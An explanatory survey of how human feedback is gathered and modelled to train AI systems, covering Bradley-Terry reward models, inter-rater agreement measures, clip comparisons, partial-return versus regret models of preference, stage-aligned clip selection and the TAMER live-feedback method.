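# How people judge long behaviour by embodied agents, compared with single text answers

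## What changes when people judge an episode instead of a text answer

When nobody can write a scoring formula for a task, developers often ask people to judge an AI system's behaviour and then train the system on those judgements. For chatbots, a person usually reads a prompt and two replies side by side, then picks the better reply. In DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an agent moved through a simulated house for five minutes while a human player gave it instructions and asked it questions. The judge watched a recording from the agent's viewpoint, with no second recording to compare it with. In one episode, an agent may fetch the right toy, knock over two others on the way and then miscount the chairs, and the judge has to turn these successes and mistakes into something a training algorithm can use.

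An embodied agent is a system that acts through a real or simulated body in a physical or game world. An episode is one complete run of the agent, from its starting situation to the end of the attempt. A segment is a short stretch of an episode, shown to a person as a clip. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions. Raters are people who judge behaviour, live or from a recording. The feedback format is the form their judgement takes, such as a choice between two clips or a mark on a timeline.

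Developers can train a policy by imitation learning, where the agent copies recorded human actions, or by reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In many games the score can serve as the reward. But for "set a cup down near you", an example from the DeepMind paper, a reward formula would have to cover every way of making the request, every way of fulfilling it, and the vagueness of "near". Reinforcement learning also needs far more judgements than people have time to give. The usual solution is a reward model, a network that learns from a limited number of human judgements to score behaviour no person has rated.

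The same terms apply to chatbots. A language model's policy picks the next piece of text, and its episode is the writing of one reply. The mathematics below therefore applies to both robots and chatbots, and the two cases differ mostly in what the rater has to do.

### From choices to a reward model

The standard bridge from human choices to numerical scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score U, its utility, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

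P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose U(A) is 2 and U(B) is 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

Nobody observes U directly. Raters supply choices, and training works backwards from those to scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model reads a post x and a summary y and puts out one number, r(x, y). For each pair in which a person preferred summary y_w to summary y_l, the training loss is

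−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If two summaries score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked the higher-scoring one and 1.31 when the rater picked the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over tens of thousands of pairs. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A over B, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A scores about 1 higher than B, so in principle the fitted gap in scores reflects how divided the raters were.

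That property rests on an unstated assumption that people divide because the two items are close in quality. A panel can also split because half of it strongly prefers one item and half strongly prefers the other, and the formula gives a gap of zero in both cases. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large sets of text comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of the pairs in one and 15% in the other. It also found that, in practice, reward models gave these contested pairs gaps much like those of pairs on which people agreed, even when every rater's vote went into training separately.

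Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning uses it to train the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model gives one score for the whole summary, and the algorithm makes high-scoring choices more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from the model they had started with, because it might otherwise produce odd summaries unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used the same arrangement, with one prompt, one reply and one reward per episode. Nothing the model writes affects the next prompt, whereas an agent that drops a cup in a house then has to deal with it.

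### What text raters do, and how long it takes

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one careful reading. These comparisons are far from independent, and the team found that shuffling them into the training set as if they were independent made the reward model overfit.

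A more recent procedure, used in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), had more people judge each pair of replies, with three to five raters per pair. Raters chose from six grades, ranging from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better", or rejected both, and explained their judgment in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but could not consult a language model. The project used more than 6,400 raters and produced about 40,000 pairs.

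Time per comparison varies more than one might expect. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons in what they call "thousands of labeler hours". One thousand hours would average 56 seconds per comparison, so the true figure was probably a few minutes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practising lawyers compare pieces of AI-written legal work and recorded a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. That is quick for legal documents, perhaps partly because each lawyer judged all three pairings of the same three documents and so had done much of the reading by the second pairing. The team also suspects that some lawyers used shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document.

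Comparing text answers can also take a long time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long replies. They had a source document to consult and deliberately difficult questions to think about. We therefore can't assume that text is always quicker to judge than video.

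### How to read an agreement figure

Whether judgements are worth training on depends partly on how often different people give the same ones, which is called inter-rater agreement. Published agreement figures are easy to misread because the same votes yield very different percentages under different measures.

The same set of votes can give different agreement rates, depending on the measure. If three raters each make a two-way choice on 100 pairs of items, and they are unanimous on 80 and split two to one on the other 20, the rate of unanimous agreement is 80%. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two raters chosen at random made the same choice. There are three possible pairs of raters for each pair of items. All three agree when the vote is unanimous and one agrees when it is split, which makes 260 matches out of 300, or 86.7%. Agreement with the majority is the share of individual votes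 that match the majority choice. All three votes match it when the vote is unanimous and two match it when the vote is split, which makes 280 out of 300, or 93.3%.

The majority figure especially overstates agreement, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each lawyer with the majority of the *other* lawyers. They found 66.2% agreement, compared with about 50% for coin tosses. This doesn't quite measure agreement about the same text, since the lawyers generally saw different documents written to the same three levels of quality.

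The agreement expected by chance also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had raters choose the best of four texts, and the researchers themselves agreed about 60% of the time. Guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, so after correcting for chance, this result is almost identical to 73% agreement on a two-way choice.

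Cohen's kappa makes the allowance explicit for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is the agreement two people would reach if each kept their usual frequency of answers but gave them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the options come up equally often, kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47 for the four-way choice above, and (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46 for 73% agreement on a two-way choice. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, works with any number of raters and with missing answers. Kappa and alpha often give similar values on the same data. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of language agents that use software tools, gives a kappa of 0.658 and an alpha of 0.663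 for the same two raters, whose raw agreement was 78.3%.

*PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic evaluators of language-model agents, allows a comparison of the measures on a real panel. Three people judged 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77. The middle two percentages in its row below are calculated from that count using the arithmetic already given.

| Three raters, two-way choice | Unanimous | Two raters match | Rater matches majority | Krippendorff's alpha |
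|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing coins | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| *PADMÉ* | 51% | 68% | 84% | 0.35 |
| The example with 80 unanimous pairs | 80% | 86.7% | 93.3% | about 0.73, if both options are equally common |

An average over a panel can hide a lot, too. Kappa between individual raters in *PADMÉ* ran from 0.12 to 0.63.

Chance correction can give a low score to raters who agree on most attempts. This weakness matters for robots and household agents, where raters often mark an attempt simply as a success or a failure. If two people each call 95 of 100 attempts successes but pick different attempts as the five failures, they agree on 90 attempts. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. That score is harsh but fair, since the two never agreed on which attempts failed. Kappa is undefined when both raters give the same answer for every item, because the formula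 then divides zero by zero. This happened on one question in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, where two raters gave the same answer for all 400 items.

### How far text raters agree

The agreement rates people usually cite for text answers are a few years old. In the 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other on 72% of two-way choices, and researchers did on 73%. The project left out comparisons where someone was indifferent, which raises the agreement rate somewhat. For InstructGPT, agreement was 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

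Agreement between researchers depended on which summaries they were comparing. It fell to about 65% when both came from one well-trained policy, and rose to about 80% when a person had written one and a weak model the other. It reached about 95% where the researchers had discussed the comparison. Discussion could evidently remove much of the disagreement, but we can't tell from the figure whether people had noticed a missed error or merely given way to each other. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Even so, the team usually paid for one label per pair and spent the money on more pairs.

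Newer figures vary widely. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 on 100 shared items. For two options chosen equally often, that corresponds to raw agreement of about 73%, about the same as in the older work. Agreement is much lower in two other studies. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests chatbots on emotional conversations, three raters' preferences matched 57.6% of the time on average, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared short stories by leading models, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070 and raw agreement barely above 50%.

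The two stories in each pair came from closely matched models, and judgments of an emotional conversation depend a lot on taste, so this result isn't evidence that raters are getting worse. As models improve, the pairs that people compare tend to become more like the hardest pairs in the 2020 breakdown.

At the other extreme, *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. This measure penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "slightly better" against "better" lowers it only a little. More importantly, Wang and colleagues computed it after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 in the first round of ratings to 0.706 after similar selection and further checks. Zhang and colleagues,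 who had the unselected ratings, found 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in MultiPref. The 0.89 figure describes the cleaned dataset and is far too high as an estimate of how often two people agree about two chatbot replies.

People also disagree with themselves. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 text comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. A rater who picks one side of a pair four times out of five will repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and two raters who both favour the same side that often will also agree 68% of the time. Agreement of about 68% between people therefore does not by itself show that they want different things.

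### Why text raters disagree

Raters often do want different things, though. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, playing a part in 38% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, respectively. The prompt was ambiguous in about a fifth of the pairs. In one, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and one reply described the server while the other imitated its command line. Outright errors in a reply played a part in 14% and 24%, where raters had missed the mistake or weighed it differently.

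The short-story ratings support the same conclusion. Six of the seven raters were internally consistent, in that their overall preference tracked at least one quality they had rated separately, but they cared about different qualities. On most dimensions, one rater favoured stories from models that reason before writing 70 to 80% of the time, while another leaned towards stories from models that do not.

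*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of rater disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the material, the task and its interface, and the raters themselves. It also separates systematic variation from random variation. This is the useful distinction for training, because adding raters averages out random slips but not real differences in taste or the effects of a vague question.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends this doubt. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure described above. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and many others form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. Raters may also interpret the same word differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally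 supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that the standard approach works tolerably where raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that does not distort those views.

By that test, some embodied tasks should be easier to judge than a chatbot's reply. Whether a duck is on a shelf is less a matter of taste than whether an answer is too long. Taste matters more in judging how smoothly or considerately the agent put it there, or whether it followed an instruction like "near". There is no reason to assume that agreement on long behaviour is higher or lower than 73%.

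Agreement between raters also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* preferred the document written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better documents were usually longer. After a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This may not be a bias, since thoroughness may be part of what makes legal work good. But raters who rely on the same shortcut will agree with one another even when it is a poor guide to quality.

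### Four questions about judging behaviour

Text comparison rests on conditions so ordinary that they are easy to overlook, and embodied agents put four of them in doubt.

Episodes are harder to compare side by side than text answers. A developer can easily send a language model the same prompt twice, but to run a robot twice from the same starting point, someone has to put every object back, and after a few seconds the two runs may have little in common anyway. DeepMind's team thought open-ended episodes in its simulated house were too dissimilar to compare. Giving up direct comparison could make judgments slower and less accurate. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers picked the better document in 66.9% of direct comparisons, while scoring documents one at a time against a checklist put the pair in the right order only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. That result comes from one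 set of checklists and is hard to separate from the effect of length. It is unclear whether something similar holds for behaviour, and how alike two starting situations must be for a comparison to reflect the agent rather than its luck.

When people judge a whole episode, it is hard to tell which moments their judgement refers to. This problem is called temporal credit assignment. An agent that acts ten times a second makes 3,000 choices in five minutes, and a verdict of "bad" at the end doesn't show which of them were at fault. One remedy is to ask raters to mark what went right or wrong. CH-Wang and colleagues tried this with text by asking people to highlight the passages they liked or disliked. Raters showed negligible agreement on the exact passages, but when a language model rewrote the disliked ones, training on the rewrites produced a better chatbot than training on plain choices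 between answers. The highlighting took 9% more of the raters' time. Marks therefore seem to help even when raters put them in different places. These results don't show whether the same is true of marks on seconds of video, or whether people who judge moment by moment punish a step that looks like a mistake but is needed for a later goal, as the DeepMind team feared they might.

A text rater can read the whole reply but may not know whether a claim is true or what the user really wanted. The InstructGPT raters, for example, were not the people who had written the prompts. A rater watching a video has these problems too, and also sees only what the camera recorded. The video may not show what is behind the agent or how hard a gripper is squeezing. If every rater watches from the same angle, they may agree perfectly on a verdict that another angle would show to be wrong, and no agreement statistic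 would reveal the mistake. Which failures does a video hide, and does it help raters to be present while the agent acts?

In ten hours, a rater can make about 310 comparisons at the lawyers' median pace, or 86 at the pace of the long text replies. In the same time, a rater can watch 120 five-minute episodes once at normal speed, or 60 pairs, whether they show games or household tasks. If three raters judge each pair, ten hours of total rating time covers only 20 pairs. To save time, developers can speed up the recording, let raters skip through it, or cut out segments of a few seconds. A reader who skims a long reply can at least see how much is left unread. Skipping through a recording raises the question of how much of an episode a rater can miss before the verdict changes.

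## Choosing between two short clips of behaviour

Showing people only a short clip of each episode can save rating time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players from choices between two clips, each one to two seconds long. Their contractors took three to five seconds per choice on average. At that pace, ten hours of rating yields 7,200 to 12,000 comparisons, compared with 60 if raters had to watch two five-minute episodes for each one.

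Researchers had trained agents from such choices before, but on much simpler problems. The 2017 work showed that the method could train large neural networks at an affordable price, and much of the later research on clip comparisons builds on it. The 2017 work also relies on an assumption about how people judge a clip, which later experiments suggest is often wrong.

### The training loop

Training starts with an agent that acts at random. A program cuts clips from the agent's runs and plays them in pairs to a contractor, who presses a key for the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip. The choices train a reward model, which then trains the agent, much as with text. These steps run at the same time, so contractors keep judging new clips as the agent improves.

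To select the pairs, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the choices, had each one predict the winner of every pair in a large pool, and sent contractors the 10% of pairs on which the predictions varied most. They call this a crude way of finding informative questions, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection.

Instead of scoring a whole reply at once, this reward model gives a score r to every step, and the utility of a clip with k steps is the sum of those scores:

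U(clip) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k

This sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as before. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and a robot clip has between 15 and 60.

The method also handles temporal credit assignment through the sum. If a contractor prefers clip A to clip B, the basic training rule pushes up the score of every step in A and pushes down the score of every step in B with equal force. That force is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice, so the scores change little when that probability was already high. A single choice can't show which of the 25 steps mattered. Over many choices, though, a stretch of empty screen appears about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so its pushes cancel out. The moment when the agent hits an enemy ship appears mostly in preferred clips, so its score rises.

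To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that contractors respond at random 10% of the time, so the model's predicted probability for any choice never exceeds 95%. Without this assumption, a few mistakes on obvious pairs could badly distort the scores.

The contractors had quite detailed instructions. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", considering only what happened in the clip and ignoring how many lives the agent had left. For a one-legged hopping robot, the better clip was the one in which its centre moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The contractors were mostly applying someone else's rule, which should make it easier for them to agree than for people judging chatbot replies. Christiano and colleagues do not report how often two contractors agreed, though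 they list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for weaker results on some games.

### What the agents learned

All the standard tasks in the experiments had a known reward formula, which the team hid from the agent. The team could therefore compare human choices with those of a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward, and compare both with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

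On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as running, swimming and reaching for a target, agents trained with 700 choices nearly matched those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. But each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the choices for two of the tasks, so small differences mean little.

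Training used 5,500 human choices for each of the seven Atari games, and the results were more mixed. Agents trained on human choices usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic choices, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic choices. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. The team suspected that short clips of this game are confusing.

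In two cases people did better than the formula. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it can learn little from the game's own score. Contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one trained on the score with a comparable algorithm. For the four-legged "ant" robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than the official formula's bonus for uprightness.

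The team also taught behaviours they had no formula for, giving the feedback themselves. The hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 choices, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 choices, and the *Enduro* agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

The team had to keep collecting choices during training. When it collected them all at the start, using the synthetic rater, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had been trained on early, clumsy play and captured only part of what makes play good. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), first had the agent imitate an expert, then used both the demonstrations and people's choices to train a reward model that could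 help the agent improve further.

### Is a clip worth the sum of its rewards?

A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. Using this sum as the clip's utility assumes that people care only about what happens during the clip. That is reasonable for a running robot, since its speed is visible at every moment, but much less so when the clip ends just before something important.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but only scrapes the wall. Partial return favours the first clip because only the second contains a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the driving in the second.

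Their alternative is to judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Let V* be the best total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step and gains 20 on arrival. Ten steps from its destination, the highest return it can still get is 20 − 10, so V* = 10. In clip A it drives three steps towards the destination, so seven steps remain and V* rises to 13. In clip B it starts from the same place but drives three steps away, so thirteen steps remain and V* falls to 7. Both clips have a partial return of −3.

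| | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, towards the destination | −3 | 10 | 13 | 10 − (−3 + 13) = 0 |
| Clip B, away from it | −3 | 10 | 7 | 10 − (−3 + 7) = 6 |

Under the partial return model, the chance of choosing A is σ(−3 − (−3)) = σ(0), or 50%. Under the regret model, A's regret is subtracted from B's, because less regret is better, so the chance is σ(6 − 0), or 99.8%.

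Chance complicates this, because someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return but still made a bad decision. For tasks involving luck, Knox and colleagues replace the actual result of each action with its average result, so that a good decision has no regret even when it turns out badly. They expect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded.

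Partial return has a second weakness, which would remain even if people's choices followed it perfectly. In the van example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes each step's reward from −1 to 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the best behaviour changes from reaching the destination quickly to driving around forever. Choices between equally long clips therefore cannot distinguish these two reward functions. The 2017 experiments largely avoided the problem because the team had already removed episodes of varying length, whose endings can give the agent information about the task.

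Knox and colleagues prove that regret does not have this weakness. Given unlimited choices from people who follow the regret model, training recovers a reward function under which the same behaviour is best. The proof doesn't show that people follow the model, and they might not, since judging regret requires knowing what the best behaviour would have been.

### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues built a game to find out how people choose, in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs a dollar, or two on brick. Coins add a dollar and roadblocks take one away. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Participants recruited online learned these values, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The team dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting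 a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 participants and 1,812 choices.

The regret model predicted the choices better. Its average loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. The difference between the models is real but modest, and neither predicts single choices well. This is partly because participants could answer "same", and the loss on that answer is always at least 0.69. In a separate check that supports regret more directly, people still tended to favour the path that left the van better placed when pairs had the same difference in partial return.

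Knox and colleagues then trained reward models on subsets of the choices and worked out the best driving policy under each. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With between 18 and 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

If anything, the setup of this comparison favoured partial return. The team had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help it, and without them it led to policies worse than random driving. But the game suits regret better than a real robot would, because the map is tiny, the reward has only six components, and participants knew what everything was worth. Estimating V* is manageable in the game, but for a robot it would mean repeatedly solving the whole task under a reward function that is still changing.

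If people judge by regret, the 2017 method probably worked because its reward model learned something other than reward. Suppose people choose the clip with less total regret, and training fits per-step scores whose sum predicts their choices. The best-fitting scores are then the negative of each step's regret. An agent that maximises them picks the best available move at every step, which is what the developer wanted. The *Enduro* result fits this account, since the contractors gave credit for getting closer to a car and not only for passing it.

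### Telling raters which rule to follow

A developer can ask people to judge clips the way a formula assumes they do, rather than look for a formula that fits how people judge. Christiano and colleagues had already done this when they told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works, using the delivery game and paths of up to three moves.

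They tried three kinds of influence. One group of participants saw each path's partial return or regret on the screen while choosing. Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback, and then chose without seeing any numbers. The mildest version changed only the question. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked the others which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule.

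| Kind of influence | Rule | People (influenced / control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
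| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any influence, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment. Training moved their choices 22 percentage points towards partial return but only 7 towards regret, partly because they were closer to regret to begin with. People who learned the regret rule also said they agreed with it more often, averaging 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.2 for those who learned the partial return rule.

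Changing a few words moved choices about 10 points towards partial return but had no clear effect for regret. A further test added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so good decisions could have bad results. Asking about "better decision-making" did not bring choices closer to regret in that test either.

The regret training didn't carry over to a different game, with a spaceship instead of a van and different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. Participants in the regret group found it harder to stay focused than those in the partial return group and were less confident in their calculations. Training raters in a toy world may therefore not prepare them to judge household robots.

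Several of these groups were very small, and the significance tests treat every choice as independent evidence, even though each person made about 50. The exclusions were also heavy and uneven. In the training experiment, the team removed 9 of the 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The groups in the on-screen experiment judged different mixes of paths, whereas those in the training experiment all judged the same 500 pairs. The large effects probably hold despite these problems, but the small ones might not.

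When people's choices and the training algorithm followed the same rule, the resulting policies usually improved too, reaching near-optimal driving more often than policies learned from the control group's choices. The exception was training people in partial return, which led to poor driving. Those participants followed the rule well, but their clips included too few examples of a van arriving early for the algorithm to determine whether each extra step was good or bad. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early arrivals helped considerably. Training people to follow a rule is therefore not enough if the algorithm can't use that rule to recover the goal from the clips they see.

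Another reason for caution about applying this outside a game is that participants knew exactly what a coin or a sheep was worth, so training changed only how they turned known values into choices. Someone judging a robot in a kitchen isn't told what each outcome is worth. A rule such as "judge only immediate outcomes" might make that person's choices more consistent while leaving out something they care about.

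The control group results also suggest that two clips should start in the same place. Choices matched regret 56% of the time when the two paths began in different places, and between 69% and 73% of the time when they began in the same place. A shared start makes the comparison easier because V*(start) is then equal for both paths and cancels out. But the experiments also differed in their question, recruitment and choice of paths, so the shared start may explain only part of the gap.

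### Clips from different stages of a task

Clips can fail to match because they start from different positions, or because they show different parts of the job. To open a window, for example, a robot arm has to grasp the handle and then pull it. If one clip shows the arm reaching and the other shows the window sliding open, a rater can pick one, but the choice gives no information about which way of reaching is better. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage misalignment.

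In one test, labellers compared pairs of one-second clips from the runs of a well-trained robot arm and tended to prefer the one from later in the task. This is weak evidence about raters in general, since the labellers were the paper's own authors and gave only 20 judgements per task. But the result doesn't fit the regret model. A well-trained arm makes few mistakes at any stage, so both clips should have a regret near zero and labellers should have chosen each about equally often. They seem to have rewarded being nearly finished. People may judge by regret when one path is plainly a mistake and by visible progress when neither is.

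STAIR is designed to pick pairs from the same stage without anyone having to define the stages. It trains a network to estimate the distance between two states, which is shorter the more easily the current policy gets from one to the other. The distance between two clips is the average of the four distances between the start and end of one and the start and end of the other. STAIR then favours pairs that are close together and on which its reward models disagree. In a blind check with 50 judgements per task, the same labellers more often saw matching stages in STAIR's pairs than in those of PEBBLE, an earlier method that selects pairs only by disagreement.

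The effect on learning was large. These are the success rates for opening a door, averaged over five training runs:

| Comparisons | STAIR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 93% |

The choices behind these figures came from a program that compared the true rewards of the two clips. Mismatched clips are no harder for such a program to compare, so the gain must come from more informative comparisons. No one has tested whether people also answer more quickly or consistently when the stages match. When Luan and colleagues made the program give wrong answers 10% of the time, STAIR kept its lead, with 49% success against 30% on a task that involved sweeping a block into a hole.

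Matching stages too strictly could also cause problems. If raters only compared reaching with reaching and pulling with pulling, nothing would teach the agent to stop reaching and start pulling. The mathematical argument for STAIR avoids this issue by assuming that the agent moves on to the next stage whatever it does, but a robot fumbling with a handle does not move on. In practice, STAIR only gives mismatched pairs less weight, so raters still compare some of them.

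### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, contractors spent most of their time working out what was happening, so shortening the clips further saved almost no time. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team aimed for the shortest clips for which this held, which were one to two seconds long. They give no figures for these findings, but the rule is sensible and easy to repeat for a new task by timing a few raters on clips of different lengths.

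Christiano and colleagues also tried comparing single frames on the robotics tasks, with a synthetic rater, and would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Compared with that work, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many choices in less than ten times the human time.

Short clips make credit assignment much easier. A choice between two videos carries at most one bit of information, however long they are. That bit covers 50 steps in an Atari comparison, but 6,000 in a comparison of two five-minute episodes at ten actions a second.

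A short clip can't show the consequences of what happens in it. A one-second clip of an arm swinging past a glass looks fine even if the glass falls in the next second. The rater has to guess what comes next, and that guess is the V*(end) term in the regret formula. Full episodes remove the need to guess. If two runs start from the same state and both continue until nothing more can happen, V*(start) is equal for both and V*(end) is zero. In tasks without luck, regret and partial return then predict the same choices, so it no longer matters which one people follow. Chatbot training mostly avoids this question too, because it usually treats a whole reply as a single step. Extra length doesn't help, though, when the camera angle makes an empty hand look as if it is holding something.

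The right length depends on how soon the results of an action become visible. A second or two is enough for running, swimming or a backflip, the tasks on which the 2017 method did best. Clips of fetching and placing objects need to run at least until the object is in its final place, preferably from a shared starting point, and clips of that length reintroduce some of the credit assignment problem. None of these experiments tested clips of different lengths on a household task with ordinary raters, so the best length between two seconds and five minutes is still unknown. A developer could also keep the whole episode and have people compare moments within it, which preserves the context without requiring a second run.

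## Rewarding an agent live while it acts

People can also judge an agent while it acts, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Nobody has to cut clips or find a second run for comparison, and the agent can improve within minutes. But the presses are hard to interpret, because they don't show which action the person meant, or whether "good" means good in itself or merely better than usual for this agent.

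Much of the research on rewarding agents live builds on TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

### How TAMER learns

TAMER learns to predict feedback from a person, called the trainer, who presses keys while the agent acts. Each press counts as +1 or −1, and several quick presses add up to stronger feedback. For each situation s and action a, the model predicts the feedback, Ĥ(s, a), and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer then presses a key, the program adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. The model doesn't change when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.

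Knox and Stone's agent doesn't plan ahead, because they expect the trainer to do so. Someone who approves of a move in the puzzle game Tetris has presumably considered the trouble it might cause ten pieces later. If so, the reward already reflects the move's long-term consequences, and the agent only has to work out which of its last few actions the reward was for.

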